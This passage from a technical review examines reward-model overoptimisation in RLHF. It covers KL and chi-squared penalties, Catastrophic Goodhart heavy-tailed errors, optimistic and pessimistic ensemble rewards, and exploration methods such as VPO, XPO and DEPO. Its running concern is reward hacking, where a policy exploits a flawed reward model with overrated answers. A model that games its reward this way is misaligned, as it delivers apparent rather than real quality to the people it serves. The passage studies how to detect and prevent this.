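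Developers can try to filter out pairs on which people simply differ. Singhal and colleagues discard a pair if the average entropy of the members' predictions exceeds 0.6 nats, which for a single prediction corresponds to a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The filter removes the undisputed pair from the four-member example and keeps the disputed one. It also removes a pair on which half the members predict 0.3 and half 0.7, although a label for that pair would be informative. In their tests, the filter gave a small improvement late in training. But their simulated rater always preferred the answer with the higher score, so the tests included no pairs on which raters really differed.

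## The case for relying on the KL penalty alone

Penalising an ensemble's disagreement and asking people to resolve it both require a reliable estimate of uncertainty. Developers who rely on the KL penalty alone think they don't need one.

In the simplest set-up, people compare answers generated by the reference policy, so the reward model learns most about answers like these. Proponents therefore expect its worst errors to be on answers that the reference policy rarely generates, and a policy that stays close to the reference policy will rarely generate them either. The experiments with gold reward models give this view some support, since quality fell only after the policy had moved some distance from the reference policy, and a penalty weight (β) of 0.01 worked best for a single reward model. The method is also simple, because the developer trains only one reward model and sets only β.

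### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is the sum over all answers y of

π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

The policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put the result into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel and leave

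β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that π* also earns the highest average reward of any policy within the same KL distance. In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit, but PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that grades each answer against others to the same prompt) earned substantially less reward for the same KL. The formula therefore describes the optimum of the KL-penalised objective better than it describes the policy PPO produces.

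Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer 0 and the good one 2, but it scores the third 4 when the true quality of that answer is −1.

| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| Good answer | 29% | 63% | 34% |
| Overrated answer | 1% | 16% | 64% |
| Average score | 0.62 | 1.91 | 3.26 |
| Average true quality | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
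| KL from reference policy, in nats | 0 | 0.69 | 2.68 |

With β = 1, the policy's true quality nearly doubles, even though the overrated answer becomes 16 times as common. With β = 0.5, the policy ends up worse than the one it started from. Compared with training on the true reward, the five-point error multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by exp(5/β), which is 148 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. In this example the growth must eventually stop, because the policy can't get any worse once it always gives the overrated answer.

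### Acting on the plain estimate

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that acts on its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty can get stuck on one option and never retry a better one. The usual remedies are optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty so that the learner tries unfamiliar options, and pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when the learner has only a fixed dataset. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a learner with a KL penalty can learn efficiently without either.

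In each round of their online algorithm, the current policy generates one answer, the reference policy generates another, and a rater compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, puts the new scores into the formula for π*, and uses the result as the next policy.

This works partly because the penalty limits how far any answer's probability can fall below its reference value. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average, Z. Their ratio, π*/π₀, therefore lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). At β = 1, every answer keeps at least 37 per cent of its reference probability, however badly the current reward model underrates it, so the learner keeps sampling the answer and can discover the mistake.

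The penalty also makes the loss from small errors shrink faster than the errors themselves. By the derivation above, a policy π falls short of the best policy, π*, by β · KL(π ‖ π*). If the learner's scores are wrong by about δ, its log-probabilities are wrong by about δ/β, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that. The loss is therefore about δ²/β, so halving the error quarters the loss. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the learner's choice from one answer to another, and the possible loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

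Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, so squared errors shrink like 1/n. The total loss over T rounds then grows like log T, whereas in ordinary bandit problems it can grow like √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. With a fixed dataset, halving the remaining loss takes about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

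Wu and colleagues also ran small simulations with six possible answers and β = 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as optimistic methods, with a slightly higher total loss.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward function, and raters must choose according to the assumed preference model. If the dataset is fixed, it must also cover the responses that the reference policy produces. The first assumption excludes much of the original problem, because it implies that every error comes from a lack of data and would disappear with enough comparisons. But a reward model that cannot distinguish confident answers from correct ones would keep its error no matter how many comparisons it was trained on.

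The loss in these results includes the KL penalty, so a small loss means that the learner has nearly found the best policy for the chosen β. That policy may still be far from the one that gives the best answers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and shows that the advantage ends once β drops below roughly √(K/T), where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. The loss then goes back to growing like √T. For 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.1.

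The guarantee for greedy sampling is also useless in practice at the weak penalties developers often use. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues' bound requires contains the factor exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1, 485 million at β = 0.1, and an 87-digit number at β = 0.01. The bound may greatly overstate the number needed, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

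Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, compared greedy sampling with a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, but the bonus method's is better when the penalty is weak because its bound lacks the exponential factor. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with three prompts and three answers, where greedy sampling lost much less under strong and moderate penalties but the bonus method overtook it as the penalty weakened. So the theory supports relying on the KL penalty alone only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy fairly close to its starting point.

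### Distance is a poor measure of error

In the three-answer example, β = 1 was the better setting because the rare answer with the high score was bad. If that answer's true quality had been 4, β = 0.5 would have been better, with an average quality of 3.26 instead of 1.91. For a given β, the KL divergence is the same whether the answer is good or bad, because it depends only on the two policies' probabilities. An ensemble might distinguish the two cases if some of its members gave the bad answer a low score.

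The premise that reward models are most reliable near the reference policy is also often false. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the answers people compared usually came from some other model. In their own dialogue experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote those answers, but the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Staying close to the small model's outputs does not keep a policy close to the reward model's training data. They regard the penalty and the ensemble as complementary, since ensembles achieved higher reward at the same KL in their experiments.

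### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of error, even a very strict limit on KL gives no protection. Whether it does depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

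Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant c. The new policy gives answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score rises by at least about c, because it earns more than t with probability c/t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/p),

where p is the reference policy's own chance of scoring above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises.

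For example, if p is 1/t³, a policy that produces an answer scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 raises its average score by at least 10 with a KL of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces an answer scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000 gets the same gain with a KL of 0.0024 nats. With a light tail, such as p = e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a KL of about 10 nats for any large t.

The policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while almost always answering as it did before training. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality does not improve. The formula for π* also fails to define a policy, because Z is infinite for every β.

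Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found no clear sign of them. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but the highest-scoring one was only about 1.9 points above the average Llama answer. It was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

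This is reassuring about ordinary reward models, although two models are a small sample and no search can cover every possible text. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. The cap is harmful only when extreme rewards are real, as with a trading system's profits. The theorem also does not imply that training would find the harmful policies, which are only one of many families that earn a high reward.

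Light tails are not enough to make the penalty safe, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality, and they show that such dependence can make selection fail even when errors average out to zero. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers correctly except for mediocre ones, with quality between −1 and 1, whose scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre answers that the noise pushed upward, so stricter selection never raises average quality much above 1.

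### A penalty on the ratio instead of its logarithm

Some researchers accept the idea of limiting distance but would measure it differently. KL divergence is the policy's average of log(π/π₀). The chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's answers, minus 1.

If training makes an answer 1,000 times as probable, the answer contributes 6.9 to the first average and 1,000 to the second. In the heavy-tailed example with a KL of 0.0024 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 10 million.

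Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prefer chi-squared because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's answers carries over to a new policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under π₀).

In the three-answer example, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is 0.5. At β = 1, χ² is 3.0, so the average error under the new policy can be at most 1.0, and the actual error is 0.8. At β = 0.5, χ² is 40.8, the limit is 3.23, and the actual error is 3.22. KL divergence gives no such general limit, as the heavy-tailed construction shows.

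Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned a similar argument into a guarantee about true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality on the reference policy's answers. Measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true quality ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

In the example, ρ is 0.86. At β = 1, the formula guarantees that average quality rises by at least 0.48, and the actual rise is 0.53. At β = 0.5, it guarantees only that average quality falls by no more than 0.54, and the actual fall is 0.53. The formula also gives the strength of the penalty, which KL theory does not. The weight on √χ² should be the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²), so the penalty should be stronger when the reward model is less accurate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated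 Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

However, nobody knows ρ exactly. A developer who asked people to rate 100 of the reference policy's answers would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none that were overrated. In that case, the estimated correlation would be perfect and the recommended penalty would be zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. They trained with five random seeds and reported the median at the best weight for each penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring chi-squared,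 although it is strong evidence for using a penalty.

When a model acts over many steps, it may matter more whether the penalty compares only the model's actions or also the states they lead to. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies could stay close to the starting policy in each individual dose and still drive patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with a KL penalty on doses did not improve on the starting policy. With a KL penalty on the resulting combinations of patient state and dose, the loss fell by about a third, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. For a single reply to a single prompt, the two KL penalties are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

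Huang and colleagues applied the idea to DPO. Their one-line change replaces log(π/π₀) in DPO's formula with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). If rewards span one point and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as it is under π₀. Their penalty lowers that limit to about 11. They prove that their method can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO's performance depends on coverage of every policy it might choose. The ideal β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, so a practical setting gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

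This conclusion about KL and the greedy-sampling result seem to conflict because the two papers judge a policy by different standards. Wu and colleagues compare it with the best policy for a fixed β and count the KL penalty in its score, while Huang and colleagues count only the true reward it earns. A learner with a KL penalty may need a small β to do well by Huang and colleagues' standard, which makes the exponential factor in Wu and colleagues' bound very large.

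Chi-squared shares a weakness with KL because both depend only on the policies' probabilities. It would penalize a rare answer that deserved its score of 4 as much as the overrated one.

### Who still uses the penalty

Most training with a learned reward model still uses the KL term. In December 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues named reinforcement learning under a KL constraint as one of the two most common approaches to alignment, alongside best-of-n. Asghari and colleagues' moving anchor is a variant of the KL constraint.

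Methods differ on whether to keep the KL penalty when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of methods for training reasoning models, describes two that keep it, REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's recipe. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning, has no KL term in its objective. It compares each sampled answer with a known correct one and trains only on questions where some samples are right and others wrong. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason at great length, follows DAPO in removing the term.

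The case for the penalty is weaker here because the score doesn't come from a learned reward model. If the check is sound, an unusual answer that passes it is correct, and its distance from the reference policy is no reason to doubt it. The penalty's other purpose, keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, still applies. DAPO limits how much the policy can gain from changing a token's probability in any one update, but its objective has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

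## Should uncertainty lower or raise the reward?

Suppose a reward model scores one answer slightly above another but is much less certain of that score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this example to argue for the lower-scoring answer, because the small difference in score doesn't justify the larger risk. A developer who can still buy labels has a reason to try the higher-scoring one, because it might be far better and a comparison would help them find out.

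Some robotics researchers add the disagreement within a reward model ensemble to the reward, whereas Coste and colleagues subtract it. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses this bonus to encourage the policy to visit states that the reward model is unsure about. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use a similar bonus when a simulated robot plans its movements, and their method learned from less data than versions without the bonus.

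### Two formulas with opposite signs

Hahami and colleagues derive both lowering and raising the reward under uncertainty from the same starting point. They treat an answer's reward as a random quantity r with a known distribution, such as one that gives each ensemble member's score equal probability, and look for the single number that should replace r when training with a KL penalty.

The optimistic derivation treats training as inference. Shift the scores so that the highest possible one is 0, and suppose that an answer with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β). The reference policy π₀ gives the prior probability of each answer. By Bayes' rule, an answer's probability given success is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r/β), which is the best policy under a KL penalty. If r is uncertain, the probability of success is the average of exp(r/β), so the policy becomes proportional to π₀(y)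 · E[exp(r/β)]. An ordinary reward would produce the same policy if it were

optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)].

This is never below the mean μ, because the exponential curve bends upwards, so high scores raise the average more than low scores lower it.

The pessimistic derivation introduces an adversary, who replaces the distribution p of the reward with a worse one, q, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The adversary minimises

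E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p).

Let q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β). Writing out the logarithms shows that the adversary's total equals

β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the last average is over p. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. The adversary can therefore force the reward down to

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

which is never above the mean.

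If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(t·r)] = exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Taking the log and dividing by t gives μ + σ²t/2. The optimistic reward sets t to 1/β, which gives μ + σ²/(2β), and the pessimistic reward sets t to −1/β, which gives μ − σ²/(2β).

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested all follow from the pessimistic formula. When β is very large, any change to the weights is heavily penalised, so the adversary leaves them alone and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which is worst-case optimisation. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

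Answer A shows how the formulas behave between these limits. Five members scored it 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and −1.0, for a mean of 2.16 and a variance of 2.51.

| β | Pessimistic, exact | Pessimistic, normal formula | Optimistic, exact | Optimistic, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 2.74 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.37 | 2.98 | 14.69 |

The adversary raises the weight on the dissenting member from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent at β = 10, but to 93 per cent at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the exact value is the lowest score plus β log 5, which is −1 + 0.16 = −0.84.

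The normal formula fails badly at β = 0.1, where both versions are far outside the range of the members' scores. For this answer, the formula is too lenient rather than too cautious whenever β is above about 0.55, because it ignores that four of the scores are close together and one is far below.

Whether uncertainty is added to or subtracted from the reward can change which answer the policy produces more often. Answer B, on which the ensemble members nearly agreed, gets a reward of about 1.8 under either formula at β = 1. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the optimistic policy produces A 2.5 times as often as B, while the pessimistic policy produces B 3.5 times as often as A.

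### What the derivation leaves open

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify either a bonus or a penalty. The ordinary penalised objective is linear in r, so averaging it over the uncertain reward replaces r with its mean. A developer who trusts the distribution and wants the highest expected reward should therefore ignore the spread. A bonus follows from assuming that success grows exponentially with reward, which favours gambles, while a penalty follows from assuming that an adversary chooses the reward. The adversary is a reasonable stand-in for an optimiser that seeks out overrated answers, but this justification depends on how optimisation behaves, which the formula assumes and doesn't establish.

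The derivation also uses β twice. In the KL penalty, β sets how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and in the adversary's problem it sets how far the reward may be from what the ensemble indicates. These two values don't have to be equal, and Hahami and colleagues say that they equate them for simplicity. They present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that leaves the developer one less setting to tune.

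The experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest that the default is far too strong. Their ensembles worked well with a KL weight of 0.01. The formula prescribes λ = 50 for that weight, but they used values of λ such as 0.1 in PPO, which is 500 times smaller. With λ = 50, answer A's reward would be about −123. The exact formula avoids this absurdity, but at β = 0.01 it gives −0.98, which is practically the lowest score. So at the weak KL penalties common in practice, the theory amounts to recommending worst-case optimisation. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate constant c, so that the adversary's penalty has weight cβ instead of β, but then the developer has to tune c.

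The paper recommends the normal formula for small ensembles because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. But five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, and a small β magnifies the error. If the true variance is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the penalty should be 2.5 but is typically off by about 1.8 points. The exact formula also has a weakness at small β, because one unusually low score determines the result. The paper reports no experiments, so it is best read as an account of the assumptions behind the existing rules.

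### Choosing the sign by whether more labels will come

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VPO, that can be either optimistic or pessimistic about reward. The developer sets a sign to +1 (optimism) when new labels can be collected and to −1 (pessimism) when the dataset is fixed. VPO needs no ensemble because it applies optimism or pessimism to the reward function as a whole.

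Every policy π is the best policy, under a KL penalty, for some reward function:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + c.

The number c doesn't depend on the answer. It is also the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach under r, so it measures how much the reward function promises. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, an optimist should prefer one with a high c and a pessimist one with a low c. VPO therefore fits the reward model by minimising

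comparison loss − sign · α · c,

where α sets the strength of the preference.

As it stands, this would accomplish nothing. Adding a constant to every score raises c but changes neither the comparison loss nor the policy. Mei and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the scores to average zero over a fixed distribution of calibration answers, much as ensemble builders centre the scores of different members. It follows that

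c = −β · (average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the calibration answers).

Optimism now means making the calibration answers less probable, which pushes the policy towards other answers, while pessimism means making the calibration answers more probable. If these answers come from the reference policy, pessimism acts as a second penalty for moving away from that policy.

In simulations with ten possible answers, the optimistic version lost slightly more reward than plain estimation over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. With fixed datasets, the pessimistic version came closer to the best policy at every dataset size tested. These results fit the theory, but the simulated problems were very small.

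### XPO and the cost of waiting for luck

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, developed a closely related bonus and explained why training might need one. Online DPO labels only what the current policy writes, so the best answer may never come up if it is very rare under the reference policy. They prove that, even with only two possible answers, there are reference policies for which online DPO has a chance of staying well short of the best policy for at least ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and that this chance doesn't shrink as β falls. The bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 but 134,000 at β = 0.01.

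This shows concretely what the exponential factor in the greedy-sampling guarantee means. A weak KL penalty allows a much better policy but does not help the learner find it.

Their method, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. The training loss then includes an extra term,

α · (sum of log π(y) over the reference policy's answers so far).

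Lowering the loss means making those familiar answers less probable, so this is VPO's optimistic case with the reference policy's answers used for calibration. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of comparisons XPO needs. The bound depends on how varied the candidate policies are and has no explicit factor of exp(1/β), but it is still exponential in the range of the true rewards, like other guarantees based on the Bradley-Terry formula.

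The practical gain is less certain. After three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another test of chat quality, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. But Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between runs with different random seeds, so a lead of about two points could be chance. XPO also had weak results in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

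### Bonuses that favour familiar answers

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind such bonuses often fails to encourage exploration as intended. They analyse a bonus equal to the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve under a reward function. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it, because raising every score by the same amount increases the bonus without changing the policy.

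With some other penalties, the bonus discourages the exploration it is meant to encourage. If the penalty is the reversed divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), the bonus becomes the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the reference policy's answers. That average is highest when π equals π₀, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. Li and colleagues extend the result to a broad family of penalties that includes chi-squared. Intuitively, the best penalised value already includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the easiest way to raise it is to increase the rewards of answers that the policy gives anyway.

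The objection applies to the bonus without centring. VPO imposes centring from the start, and Li and colleagues accept that the version of XPO used in practice encourages unfamiliar answers. They propose a test for whether a bonus works as intended, which requires it to encourage an answer more strongly the rarer that answer has been, and they give a family of bonuses that pass. One of these rewards the policy for lowering π(y) on answers that the reference policy generates.

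On ordinary prompts, their bonuses brought small gains. On a Mistral model, the best of the three had a win rate of 81.0 per cent over the starting model, compared with 78.4 for DPO and 79.7 for XPO. On Llama 3, it had 75.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 for DPO and 72.4 for XPO. The variety of the sampled text hardly changed.

A test on mathematics is more informative because it uses problems whose correct answers the model rarely writes, which is the case exploration is meant for. Li and colleagues kept only the 12,000 problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model failed to solve within two attempts. A program checked the answers, so a flawed reward model could not distort the labels. Averaged over three benchmarks, the DPO policy solved 56.9 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, while the policies trained with bonuses solved between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent.

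These bonuses equate uncertainty with rarity, though. A string of random characters is extremely rare under the reference policy, but a reward model may be right to score it low. A rare kind of answer gets the same bonus whether raters have rejected it a hundred times or never seen it. An estimate of reward uncertainty, from an ensemble or another source, could distinguish the two cases.

### DEPO: a bonus that depends on past comparisons

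Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use such an estimate. Their method, DEPO, computes for each pair of answers

b = γ · √(dᵀV⁻¹d),

where d is the difference between the two answers' features and V adds up the evidence from all earlier comparisons. This is nearly the formula of the Bayesian linear head, so b likewise shrinks as labels accumulate. A frozen language model supplies the features, and γ scales b to a typical size chosen by the developer.

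In the theoretical version, the policy's reward is the estimated probability that its answer beats another one, calculated as if its lead were b points larger. This follows the upper confidence bound rule for bandit problems, which judges each option by the upper end of its plausible range of payoffs. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) applies the same rule more directly by adding a bonus to the reward and computing the best policy for that higher reward.

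Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and another bonus method, POPO, over three rounds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, using test results to decide each comparison in favor of the program that passed more tests.

| | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 41.6% |
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
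| Grade-school mathematics | 77.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Coding, easy problems | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Coding, medium problems | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Coding, hard problems | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.7% |

DEPO matched or beat the other methods throughout, and its comparisons covered more directions of the feature space than theirs did. There are two reasons to doubt that the uncertainty estimate produced the gains.

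The first is the form of the bonus in the actual training code. To save computation, Zhang, Tang and colleagues apply it only to answers already in the dataset, as

α · s(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + b),

where s is the logistic function. Here b is a fixed number that training can't change, so it matters only through the slope of s, which sets how strongly training raises an answer's probability. Adding b to the argument changes that slope by a factor of at most exp(b). They chose a typical b of 0.02, so the uncertainty estimate usually changes the push on an answer by no more than 2 per cent. And because s is steepest at zero, a larger b weakens the push on any answer that is at least as probable as it was under the reference policy. They compared typical sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, but a run with b set to zero would be needed to show what the estimate adds.

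The second is how the results vary with α. The default gave a win rate of 92.8 per cent on AlpacaEval prompts, and doubling it gave 89.6. A bonus one-tenth as strong as the default should behave much like plain DPO, but it gave 90.2, below DPO's 91.2. Either DEPO requires careful tuning or the results vary more between runs than the reported margins imply.

### Choosing what to label and what to reinforce

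A reward bonus for uncertainty changes which answers the policy writes, and therefore which ones raters see, but it also changes which answers training makes more probable. The case for optimism is about what raters see, since uncertain answers are worth labeling, while the case for pessimism is about training, since the scores of uncertain answers may be too high. Much of the conflict disappears when a developer chooses which answers to label separately from which answers to reinforce.

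Asghari and colleagues already separate them, because they use their ensemble only to choose questions for the rater. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) supports this arrangement theoretically when rewards are linear in known features. Its algorithm selects the most uncertain comparison for labelling in each round, then outputs the policy that maximises the average of its reward estimates. Because these comparisons reduce uncertainty in every direction of the feature space, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the data happened to cover good answers, as it would with passively collected data. Penalising uncertainty therefore adds little once there are enough well-chosen labels.

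Optimism about single answers is also an indirect way to choose which answers to compare, because a label shows only which of two answers is better. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the sampling rules of existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently for this reason, and instead targets uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. An ensemble can provide different estimates for different decisions. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, add and subtract a multiple of the same σ to get an upper and a lower bound for every answer.

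Some conflict remains when the trained policy also writes the candidates. Suppose again that answers A and B are equally common under the reference policy, and that the policy is trained on the exact pessimistic reward. At β = 1, it still writes A 22 per cent of the time, so 16 samples will almost certainly include A and the ensemble can select it for a rater. At β = 0.1, the policy writes A about once in 125 billion answers. No selection rule can then send A to a rater, so the ensemble's disagreement about it is never resolved. Training on the mean would have kept A common, even if the dissenting member was right to score it low.

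A developer could avoid this by training two policies, one on an optimistic reward to write candidate responses for raters and one on a pessimistic reward for release. This takes more computation and suits paid annotation better than a live product. With a fixed dataset, an optimistic reward adds risk without benefit because no new labels will be collected.

Coste and colleagues varied the reward but not the choice of labels, while Asghari and colleagues varied how they collected labels without adding a penalty. Testing both would take four conditions, combining two ways of choosing comparisons (at random or by the ensemble's variance) with two training rewards (the mean score or the mean minus a penalty). A fifth condition would add the separate optimistic policy for writing candidates. Each condition would need the same number of labels, several random seeds, a KL penalty weak enough for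 overoptimisation to appear, and a judge that had not supplied the labels. The experiment would also need repeated rounds of labelling and training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier work had not studied overoptimisation systematically in that setting.

If penalising ensemble disagreement helps when labels are collected at random but not when they are chosen by disagreement, then choosing labels well makes the penalty unnecessary. If the penalty helps equally in both cases, developers should subtract disagreement from the reward when training the policy and favour high disagreement when choosing what to label. And if choosing labels by disagreement stops helping once the policy trains on a penalised reward, but helps again when a separate policy is rewarded for disagreement, then the penalty has been keeping the main policy from producing the answers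 that most needed a label.

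## Do the members make the same mistakes?

A developer may subtract the spread of the members' scores from the reward, add it, or use it to choose comparisons, but in every case the ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Suppose every member overrates long answers by two points, so the policy learns to write long answers. The members' scores for a long answer are close together, so a penalty on the spread subtracts almost nothing. A rule that sends raters the pairs members disagree on does not select that answer, and Thompson sampling never draws a member that scores it low.

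### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the developer has already centred the scores. A member's error is then the amount by which its score for an answer exceeds the answer's true quality. Let these errors have mean zero and variance s², and let ρ now stand for the correlation between the errors of any two members. If ρ is not negative, each error can be split into two parts:

error of member i = c + uᵢ.

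The part c is the same for every member and has variance ρs². The part uᵢ is the member's own and has variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging k members leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the other part by k, so

variance of the mean score's error = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The spread depends only on the members' own parts. Because c moves all the scores up or down together, it cancels when the developer subtracts the mean from each score. With the divisor k − 1,

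expected σ² = s²(1 − ρ).

For five members and s² = 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean score's error | Expected σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.8, the mean score is typically wrong by about 0.92 points, while σ is only about 0.45. A developer who assumed independent errors would underestimate the error even more, because the usual formula for the variance of an average divides σ² by k. This gives 0.04, which is too small by a factor of 21.

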